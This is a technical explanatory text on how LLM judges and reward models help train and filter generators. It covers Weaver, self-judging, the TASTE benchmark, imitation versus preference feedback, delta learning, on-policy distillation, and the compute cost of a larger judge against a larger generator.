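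The two rates determine how much a judge helps when it filters a generator's answers. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers is right, the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right answers, and it rejects a share $b$ of the wrong ones. Of all the answers, $pa$ are right and accepted, and $(1-p)(1-b)$ are wrong but accepted. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-b)}$$

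With invented numbers, a weaker generator can end up ahead of a stronger one:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering, $p$ | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Right answers accepted, $a$ | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Wrong answers rejected, $b$ | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy after filtering, $p'$ | 0.75 | 0.73 |

For the weaker generator, the calculation is $0.45/(0.45+0.15)$. The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds:

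$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{1-b}$$

Filtering with the judge multiplies the odds of a right answer by 3 for the weaker generator but by only 1.84 for the stronger one. If the judge had detected the stronger generator's errors as well as the weaker one's, filtering would have raised the stronger generator's accuracy to 82%. The judge accepts 60% of the weaker generator's answers and 75% of the stronger one's, so each accepted answer takes about 1.7 drafts from the weaker generator and 1.3 from the stronger one.

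Something close to this happened with two of Google's Gemma models. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points, closing 75.7% of the gap. Over the full sets of questions, filtering closed less of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator, mostly 30% to 50%.

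A stronger judge didn't always help much more than a weaker one. GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the generator was strong. Both judges accepted nearly all correct answers to the easiest problems, and both missed many of the strong generators' mistakes. A developer could save money by using the smaller judge in these cases, but neither judge improved accuracy by more than about ten points. These results suggest that a better judge isn't the natural remedy once a generator becomes strong.

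### Combining weak judges

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measure how much poor judging costs. If a generator writes $K$ answers to each question, Pass@$K$ is the share of questions for which at least one answer is right. The generation-verification gap is

$$\text{Pass@}K - \text{share of questions for which the judge picks a right answer}$$

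They had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, then compared several ways of choosing one:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% | 23.5 |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% | 19.7 |
| Single reward model with the best RewardBench score | 72.7% | 19.2 |
| Plain average of the top ten reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 |
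| Weaver, a weighted combination of judges | 87.7% | 4.2 |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% | 0 |

The generator could already answer most of these questions, and better selection brought out that ability without any change to the generator.

Weaver combines 33 reward models and LLM judges, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. It turns their scores into votes to accept or reject an answer, then uses each vote to update the odds that the answer is right. If a judge accepts a fraction $a$ of right answers and rejects a fraction $b$ of wrong ones, its vote to accept multiplies the odds by $a/(1-b)$, and its vote to reject multiplies them by $(1-a)/b$. Suppose half of the answers are right, and three judges have $(a, b)$ values of (0.90, 0.70), (0.70, 0.60) and (0.60, 0.60). If the first two accept an answer and the third rejects it, the odds are $3 \times 1.75 \times 0.67 = 3.5$, which is a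 78% chance that the answer is right.

These weights require knowing how accurate each judge is, which would normally take many labelled answers. Weaver estimates it from how often the judges agree. In a simplified case, half of the answers are right, and judge $i$ gives the correct verdict with probability $q_i$ on right and wrong answers alike. If the judges make independent mistakes, the rate $A_{ij}$ at which judges $i$ and $j$ agree satisfies

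$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2q_i - 1)(2q_j - 1)$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, judges 1 and 3 agree 66%, and judges 2 and 3 agree 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $(2q_1-1)^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$ and $q_1 = 0.9$, which means judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The other two judges are right 80% and 70% of the time. This solution assumes that the judges do better than chance, but it uses no labelled answers. Weaver's actual model lets a judge's accuracy differ between right and wrong answers, and it needs labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how many answers are right.

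Both steps rely on the judges making independent mistakes. If several judges share a bias, the method will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Weaver's results come from questions with definite answers, where judges' errors may overlap less than they do among preference judges trained on similar labels.

Running more than 30 judges on every answer also takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter judge to reproduce the combined scores, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They also tried Weaver with an 8-billion-parameter generator and judges no larger than that. It reached 70.0%, close to the 71.6% they got by taking the 70-billion-parameter generator's most common answer.

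### Models that judge their own answers

A self-rewarding model writes several answers to a prompt, judges them, trains on its own verdicts and repeats the process. Liu and colleagues found a correlation across different models between how well they write and how well they judge. If this also holds within one model as it trains, each round could produce a better judge for the next. They suggest this but did not test it, and a correlation across models doesn't establish it.

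By the odds formula, a model's verdicts help only if it accepts its right answers more often than its wrong ones. A model that makes a false claim because it learned it as fact will probably accept the same claim when it judges. If it accepts its right and wrong answers at the same rate, say 95%, filtering leaves its accuracy unchanged.

The evidence on one round of self-judging is mixed. Swamy and colleagues had DPO-trained models pick the best of their own summaries, which raised the win rate, though a separate judge was significantly better at ranking the summaries. On the questions used to test Weaver, one method that has the generator check its own answers did no better than taking the first answer.

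Later rounds may also bring smaller gains. Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, and training then brings the model's unfiltered accuracy to 75%. With the same detection rates of 0.90 and 0.70, another round would raise accuracy to 90%. But if the model's remaining errors are harder to detect and the rates become 0.92 and 0.50, that round would raise it to only about 85%.

For open-ended answers, each round may also reinforce the model's own preferences, unless occasional human labels or a judge from another model family provide an outside signal.

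### Judging research proposals

Most of these results on detecting errors come from questions with definite answers, which a judge can often solve for itself. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked judges which of two AI safety research proposals was better, which is a matter of expert opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

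The researchers found this hard too. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement reached 68% for judgements where the researcher reported strong confidence. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with these labels 77% of the time.

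In August 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Other models scored as low as 41%, and none of them was clearly better than chance. They included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability does not seem to predict good judging here. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5's lead over chance is narrow and most differences between models are unreliable.

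The failures were partly systematic. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Baig and colleagues explain that models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original research question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which, given its overall score, implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy by 17 points.

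A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to give a considered opinion. By the reader's estimate, the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 used little text for its reasoning and couldn't search the web. More reasoning did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

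Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human experts, partly because Fable 5 already did better on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. In these tests, though, generation was ahead of judging. One model wrote all the proposals, and experts clearly preferred some to others, but even the best judge picked the preferred one only 60% of the time.

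## Learning from a stronger model's answers or from its judgements

A developer with access to a model stronger than the generator can use it either to write answers for the generator to imitate or to judge answers the generator has written.

Imitation is supervised learning that minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the strong model's answer, so every token of that answer is a target. Imitation can teach the generator to write something it would never have written on its own. A verdict on two answers carries at most one bit of information and can only favour answers that already exist, but it can address mistakes the generator makes, which the strong model's answers may never contain.

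People usually find it easier to compare answers than to write them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that comparing can be more expensive than writing when a model does the work. With a 50-token prompt and 300-token answers, a model processes 350 tokens to write one answer but at least 650 to compare two. Models read tokens faster than they write them, so the prices may differ less than the token counts, but the developer also has to produce the answers being compared.

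### GPT-4 as author and as critic

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a strong model helps more by writing answers for a weaker model to learn from or by judging the weaker model's answers. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations with answers by GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude answer the same prompts. The models they trained came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

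Some generators learned only by imitating another model's answers to all the prompts. Others imitated its answers to 10% of the prompts and learned from feedback on the rest. For each of the remaining prompts, GPT-4 or Claude compared the generator's answer with the other model's, and DPO trained the generator on these judgements. AlpacaEval then measured how often each generator's answers to 805 instructions beat those of an older GPT-3 model. The model that gave the feedback also graded this final test.

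For models first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, training on GPT-4's feedback could raise the win rate by more than 10 points, though Llama 7B gained much less. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better, whichever base model they started from. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude. Much of the apparent benefit of feedback came from using a stronger model to give the feedback than to write the answers.

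The choice of generator also mattered more than the answers that the critic compared. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on feedback about their own answers and about each other's:

| Generator | Win rate after feedback on Llama's answers | Win rate after feedback on Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the answers moved the win rate by 2.6 points, about the size of the noise, while changing the generator moved it by 23.5 points.

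The training algorithm made a difference too. Starting from the same Mistral model, Sharma and colleagues gained 14.4 points with DPO but at most 3.4 with PPO, which they attribute partly to a limited computing budget.

They argue that feedback is weak because the generator rarely writes answers as good as GPT-4's, so the critic has few excellent answers to reward. The formula for the best generator under a KL penalty shows how much this matters. Suppose a polite reply scores 1 point above every other reply and the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.1. Training can then multiply the odds of the polite reply by at most $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. If the generator wrote it once in 10,000 attempts, its share rises to 69%, but if it wrote it once in a million, its share rises to only 2%. A sample of 40,000 answers would probably not include a reply that rare. Feedback could still beat imitation if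 the generator sometimes wrote better answers than the ones it would otherwise imitate.

These results support improving the generator through better examples and a better base model. They apply only where a stronger model is available to write the examples, as GPT-4 was for the small open models of 2024. The grading is also hard to interpret, because using the critic as the final grader should favour feedback, while GPT-4's preference for answers like its own should favour imitation. No human graders checked the outcome.

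Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending the result to human feedback. Annotators may prefer detailed answers that they wouldn't take the time to write, so a model can learn more from their choices than from answers they write themselves.

### Improving a model with pairs of weaker answers

Later work found that useful preference pairs may not require a strong model to write or judge the answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) started with Tulu 3 8B SFT and the 271,000 prompts behind its usual preference data. In the usual method, large models answer the prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead had a small model write every preferred answer and an even smaller one write every rejected answer. This removed the labelling cost and cut the computation for writing answers to about 6% of the original.

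The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks. Tulu scored 57.2 before this training:

| Preferred answers | Author's own score | Rejected answers | Tulu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 | Llama 3.2 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Usual data, scored by GPT-4o | – | – | 63.0 |

Imitating weak answers has the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with older models' answers, imitation lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on pairs with those same answers as the preferred responses raised it to 64.5.

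A simpler test shows why the two methods differ. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about six bold section headings per answer. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote about four. After DPO training to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. DPO had taught it to write more headings rather than to aim for three, and the data set no upper limit.

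Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for simple classifiers. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles to the truth for the generator, the author of the preferred labels and the author of the rejected ones. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be their errors, meaning the parts of their directions at right angles to the truth. With enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the generator very probably improves if

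$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

Suppose the cosines are 0.6 for the generator, 0.3 for the preferred author and 0.1 for the rejected author. The left side is then $0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.128$. The right side is large only if the preferred author's errors are more like the generator's than the rejected author's are. Unrelated errors in many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the right side is usually close to zero and the generator improves, even though both authors are weaker. But language models trained on similar text may share errors, in which case the right side may not be close to zero.

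The method's rule that the larger model wins is still a judge of sorts. This rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave a similar final score of 62.9. The rule may be less reliable elsewhere. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found that, for reasoning pairs that known answers could separate, the rule matched those answers only about 66% of the time.

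The gains grew with the quality gap between the two models that wrote the answers, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But Tulu got worse when it was trained to prefer the answers of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of its 14- or 32-billion-parameter relatives, possibly because DPO made good answers less probable along with the slightly worse ones.

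Tulu also gained less from imitating the 72-billion-parameter model than from being trained to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's answers to weaker ones. This seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, but they started from base models, while Tulu had already imitated strong answers, including some from GPT-4o. Imitation may therefore be most useful early in training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later model from the Allen Institute for AI, fits this explanation. Further imitation of Qwen3-32B's reasoning hurt the model, but training it to prefer that reasoning to worse answers helped.

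Weak pairs can also improve reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics. Training it to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model's worked about as well as training it to prefer DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to its incorrect ones. They also ran DPO on every combination of right and wrong solutions from a single model. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. Some of the gain therefore doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that random rewards could bring out existing abilities.

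### When the pairs teach style instead

The strongest evidence against relying on weak pairs comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and replaced its answers with ones from one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.80 points, while the versions built from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 on average. The original data also raised the average score of all six other generators tested, while answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B made half of them worse.

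Their explanation is that the generator learns to recognise the larger model's style. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of preferred and rejected answers that contain some feature, such as bullet points. Looking at that feature alone is enough to pick the preferred answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a classifier that looks only at bullet points can identify the larger model's answer with 75% accuracy. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. The larger Qwen3 model's answer was also longer in 82% of pairs. For mathematics answers from one pair of models, formatting alone separated preferred from rejected answers perfectly.

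Using nine authors, ranked by their benchmark results instead of by a judge, reduced the problem. The average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2-1.5B, but Mistral 7B didn't benefit. All these gains were well below those from the judged data, but that data also has different authors, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the judge alone.

The disagreement with Geng and colleagues is unresolved. They matched the results of a similar judged dataset with OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger relative of Curci and colleagues' generator, using a Qwen2.5 pair that Curci and colleagues didn't test. Weak pairs can work, but a developer can't assume that every pairing of a larger and a smaller model will.

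### Grading every token

On-policy distillation combines the detail of imitation with feedback on the generator's own answers. The generator writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, reads it and computes how probable it would have found each token. The grade for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the generator, and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. Suppose the generator begins "I was" and continues with "busy", to which it gave a probability of 0.40 and the teacher 0.02. The grade is $\log(0.02/0.40) \approx -3.0$, so training makes that word less likely at that point. When the two models agree, the grade is zero.

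The teacher can grade a whole answer in a single pass, without writing anything, but the developer needs access to its token probabilities. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, gives an example in which a 4-billion-parameter model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and ignores the fact that they melt. The teacher's grades are lowest where the reasoning goes wrong. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it is predictable from the preceding text.

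This detail makes training much cheaper. Thinking Machines quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen3 team on a mathematics competition:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own test, Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate answers to 400,000 prompts, reaching 60% on the same competition. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% by imitation alone would have taken about two million prompts in total, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation. The estimate extrapolates from a trend, and the ninefold figure assumes that the answers to imitate already exist.

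A teacher that scores higher than the generator can still make it worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter generator that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family into it. The teacher scored slightly higher, yet the generator fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning. Using the generator's earlier version as the teacher had almost the same effect. The larger model had learned from the same kind of data as that earlier version, so distillation apparently returned the generator to its old way of reasoning.

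Teachers that had gone through further reinforcement learning produced much larger gains. Of two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar scores, the one whose likely next tokens overlapped more with the generator's worked better. Li and colleagues also found that the grades became less reliable later in long answers, so the method may be less suitable for long tasks.

Thinking Machines calls the grade "unhackable", in the sense that a high grade always means the teacher would probably have behaved the same way. The generator can still learn the teacher's mistakes and biases. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, so it is less clear how well the method transfers human preferences.

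### When there is no stronger model to copy

A developer who already has the best available generator has no better model for it to imitate, and training it on its own answers doesn't help. When Geng and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its average score fell from 63.9 to 62.7. Training it instead to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model raised the score to 64.3. Any developer with an older or smaller model can create such pairs, but the gain is small, and nobody has shown that it can be repeated over successive rounds of training.

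On-policy distillation remains useful for copying abilities between versions of a model. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, which raised its knowledge score on them from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought instruction following back up to 83%, and knowledge rose to 41%.

The teacher can also be a copy of the generator that has been trained with reinforcement learning. In one test, Thinking Machines transferred what such a copy had learned back to the base model, using 50 to 100 times less computation than the reinforcement learning had taken. The copy had first learned it from rewards for correct answers. Distillation therefore lets a leading developer reproduce an improvement with less computation, but it doesn't provide the reward needed to produce that improvement originally.

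For work without checkable answers, that reward has to come from people or a judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) found that a judge trained on an LLM's preferences could give results comparable to one trained on human preferences, for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue. A better judge is therefore more useful to a developer at the frontier than to one who can copy a stronger model, as long as the judge can still recognise improvements when the answers are already better than those it learned from.

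## Enlarging the judge compared with enlarging the generator

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues at SynthLabs and Stanford University published the most direct test of whether a larger judge or a larger generator helps more. They trained generators to write short stories and varied the sizes of the judge and the generator separately. All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and generators of 0.6 to 8 billion.

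### From Reddit votes to a set of judges

The preference labels came from LitBench, a collection of paired stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompts. The pairs were filtered by vote margin, engagement, posting time and length, and the story with more votes counts as the better one. The voters may never have compared the two stories directly. A 32B model was trained on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the reference judge. It then relabelled about 21,800 further pairs, which Raychev and colleagues used to train the smaller judges, and it also graded the generators. The smaller judges were therefore trained on the reference judge's preferences rather than directly on the votes.

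Each size of judge came in two versions. The verdict-only judges learned through supervised training to output A or B, as the reference judge had. The reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned through GRPO, with eight attempts at each comparison and a reward for the right verdict. Raychev and colleagues chose GRPO after trying several ways to train a 4B reasoning judge:

| Training | Agreement with the reference judge |
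|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitation of its own successful reasoning | 60.7% |
| Imitation of a 32B model's reasoning | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

The GRPO reward included a bonus point for correct verdicts when the judge was mostly right in both answer orders. The bonus had almost no effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which doubled when the bonus turned every reward of 1 in the group into a 2.

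### More accurate judges, worse generators

The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the verdict-only judges at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds to train generators with online DPO for about 460 steps, with 192 prompts per step. The reference judge compared snapshots of the generators taken every ten steps, and each run's score is the average Elo rating of its five best snapshots. By this measure, verdict-only judges trained the better generator in seven of eight settings:

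| Generator | Judge | Lead of the verdict-only judge, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4B | 4B | +141 | 93 to 189 |
| 4B | 8B | +25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4B | 14B | +193 | 134 to 257 |
| 8B | 4B | +243 | 189 to 343 |

The intervals cover only the noise from a limited number of story comparisons. They don't show how much the results would vary between training runs, because each setting had only one run per judge.

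A similar reversal occurred during the training of the 4B reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced a better generator.

Judge accuracy still mattered. Generators peaked much higher with the trained 4B judges than with the same models without judge training, at 961 against 476 for verdict-only judges and 803 against 542 for reasoning judges. But the generator trained with the trained reasoning judge later overoptimised and ended slightly below the one whose reasoning judge had no such training.

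One possible reason for the reversal is that some wrong verdicts do more harm than others. Let $m_\theta(x,y)$ again be the log of how much more probable training has made answer $y$. If a judge reverses the correct label on stories $y_1$ and $y_2$, the gradient of the DPO loss changes by

$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta\big[m_\theta(x,y_1) - m_\theta(x,y_2)\big]$$

which depends on the stories. Two judges that are wrong equally often can therefore push a generator in different directions. They also remove different pairs from training, because they contradict themselves on different pairs when the order changes. Raychev and colleagues didn't measure either effect.

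The choice of final grader may also explain part of the result. That grader, the reference judge, gives verdicts without reasoning, so the verdict-only judges may share more of its quirks. The Meta and Yale study found the opposite pattern with a reference judge that reasons. In both studies, the judges that did better worked the same way as the final grader.

Raychev and colleagues checked the result with another model, the 235B version of Qwen3, which compared 80 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story from a generator trained by a verdict-only judge and one from a generator trained by a reasoning judge. The model chose the story from the verdict-only side in 17 of 40 pairs with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges, or 42 of 80 overall, which is close to chance. The reversal is therefore well supported only if one accepts the reference judge's preferences.

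### Adding parameters to one model or the other

The central comparison starts from a 4B generator and a 4B judge and enlarges one of them:

| Generator | Judge | Elo with a verdict-only judge | Elo with a reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | about 1,326 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |

With verdict-only judges, doubling the generator's size added 178 points, so the larger generator would win about 74% of comparisons with the smaller one. Doubling the judge's size added only 46 points, or a win rate of 57%. Each change added four billion parameters, for a total of 12 billion, so enlarging the generator was clearly the better use of the same number of parameters. A 14B judge nearly closed the gap, but it needed ten billion extra parameters.

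With reasoning judges, doubling the judge's size raised the rating by about 162 points, compared with 76 for doubling the generator's size. Enlarging the judge further, to 14B, lowered the rating.

The larger generator may have gained less here because it overoptimised sooner. Under the 4B reasoning judge, the 8B generator peaked at around step 130 and the 4B generator at around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. Gao and colleagues found that a larger generator did not exploit its judge sooner, but they measured progress by how far training had moved the generator, not by the number of steps. A larger generator might cover the same distance in fewer steps.

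Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of generator, judge and type of judge. It assumes that each doubling of a model's size adds a fixed number of Elo points:

| Type of judge | Points per doubling of the generator | Points per doubling of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning | 119 | 116 |

The 136 points are far more than the 46 gained by moving from a 4B to an 8B verdict-only judge. The fitted figure averages over judges from 0.6B to 14B, and the gains across that range were uneven. Moving from 8B to 14B, less than a doubling, added 117 points. The formula typically misses the measured ratings by about 51 points, so the generator's 40-point advantage is weak evidence. For reasoning judges, the fit shows practically no difference.

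Raychev and colleagues varied the judge's size only with a 4B generator, and the generator's size only with a 4B judge. They have no results for an 8B generator with an 8B or 14B judge, so we can't tell from this study whether a larger judge becomes more valuable as the generator grows.

The DPO constant $\beta$ had a larger effect than either model's size. All the runs in the comparison used a $\beta$ of 0.02. In a separate set of runs with a verdict-only judge, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from less than 400 to more than 1,100. Ratings from the two sets of runs aren't on a common scale, but this increase is several times larger than any gain from doubling a model's size. The ranking of sizes could also change at a different $\beta$.

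### What the ratings don't measure

No people graded the stories, and the second model judge did not compare generators trained with judges of different sizes. The comparison of sizes therefore depends on one 32B model's judgments.

Ratings were also high despite a serious fault. At the peak of the run with a 4B generator and a 4B verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect this repetition because it isn't shown the stories for other prompts. A person who used the generator for a week would easily notice it.

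The ratings measure the finished generator, including any advantage it had before training. An 8B model probably writes better stories than a 4B model from the start, so the 178 points are not all a gain from training. This matters to a developer who already has a generator and wants to know how much a judge can still improve it, but not to one who can choose either generator and wants the best final product.

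### Counting compute

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the compute for reinforcement learning into writing answers, judging them and updating the generator. If the generator has $N$ parameters, the judge has $R$, and training uses each of $T$ generated tokens once, their estimate is

$$C = c_f\,N\,T + c_f\,R\,T + c_b\,f\,N\,T$$

The constants $c_f$ and $c_b$ are the amounts of compute per parameter needed to process a token and to learn from it. The factor $f$ is 1 in ordinary training and somewhat lower when training adjusts only a small set of added weights, as in these experiments.

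One study trained Qwen2.5 generators with 1.5B to 7B parameters on mathematics. A larger generator uses more compute per token, so it gets less training on a fixed compute budget. A 3B generator took half as many steps as a 1.5B one.

A learned judge uses part of the same compute budget. When a program checked the answers, the 3B run with the highest reward used 72% of its compute on updates. With a 7B judge that scored each step of the reasoning, this share was 44%. The formula accounts for nearly all of the difference. The 7B judge raises the compute for writing and scoring from 3 to 10 units per token, so the 28% used for them grows to $28 \times 10/3 \approx 93$% of the original budget, and the share for updates falls to $72/(72+93) \approx 44\%$. As Wilhelm and Kao point out, the lower share doesn't mean that a generator needs less learning when it has a judge.

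The judge also helped little on these tasks. The best generator trained with it answered 71.4% of 500 mathematics questions correctly, compared with 70.8% for the best one trained with a program that checked only the final answer. This difference is well within random variation. The experiments used one model family and few repeated runs, and they provide little evidence about tasks where no program can check the answer.

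The same kind of accounting changes the picture for the story-writing experiments. A common approximation is that learning from a token takes three times as much compute as reading it. For each token of a story, the generator writes it ($N$), the frozen copy that DPO needs reads it ($N$), and the update learns from it ($3N$). The judge reads it twice ($2R$), because it sees every pair in both orders. The total is

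$$5N + 2R$$

The judge's own training adds about $1.5R$ if it makes one pass through the 21,800 pairs, in both orders, and their stories are about as long as the generated ones. With sizes in billions of parameters, the estimates for verdict-only judges are:

| Generator | Judge | Cost of training the generator | Cost including the judge's training | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 28 | 34 | 1,467 |
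| 4B | 8B | 36 | 48 | 1,513 |
| 8B | 4B | 48 | 54 | 1,645 |
| 4B | 14B | 48 | 69 | 1,630 |

The 8B generator and the 14B judge took the same compute to use in training. The resulting generators were almost equally good, since a 15-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons. The generator's large advantage per parameter disappears at equal training compute because each extra parameter in the generator takes two and a half times as much compute as one in the judge. If the judge's own training counts too, the larger generator takes about a fifth less compute. But a developer can reuse a judge to train several generators, which spreads the compute used to train the judge across them.

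Reasoning judges need more computation because they also write. If each story has 1,000 tokens and each verdict comes with 500 tokens of reasoning, the total computation becomes $5N + 2.5R$, which is 50 for the 8B generator with the 4B judge and 40 for the 4B generator with the 8B judge. The second combination also had the higher rating, so with reasoning judges the larger judge was the better choice for both rating and computation, before counting its own training. These estimates cover only arithmetic, and writing is slower than reading for the same amount of arithmetic, so a reasoning judge may still make training take longer.

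### The cost after training

After training, only the larger generator keeps adding to the cost. By the same estimate, an 8B generator costs 8 units per token in use and a 4B generator costs 4. Training with either the 8B generator or the 14B judge costs 48 units per token for about 177,000 stories. The extra 4 units per token of using the 8B generator therefore add up to the cost of the whole training run after

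$$177{,}000 \times \frac{48}{4} \approx 2.1 \text{ million stories}$$

A popular service could generate that many stories in a day, so it would do better with the 4B generator and the 14B judge, even if the stories were slightly worse. A research group that needs only 10,000 stories can ignore the difference in running costs and choose whichever option is easier to train.

Best-of-*n* sampling removes this advantage, because scoring 16 drafts with a 14B judge takes far more compute than writing one answer with an 8B generator.

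### Larger judges in other experiments

An earlier study, *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), found smaller benefits from enlarging the judge. It trained a 9B generator with scalar reward models of 9B and 32B as judges. Both judges learned from the same mix of chat preferences, mathematics and code. The table shows the generator's average score after GRPO on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and knowledge. Its average before GRPO was 50.7.

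| Judge | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 53.6 | 53.9 |

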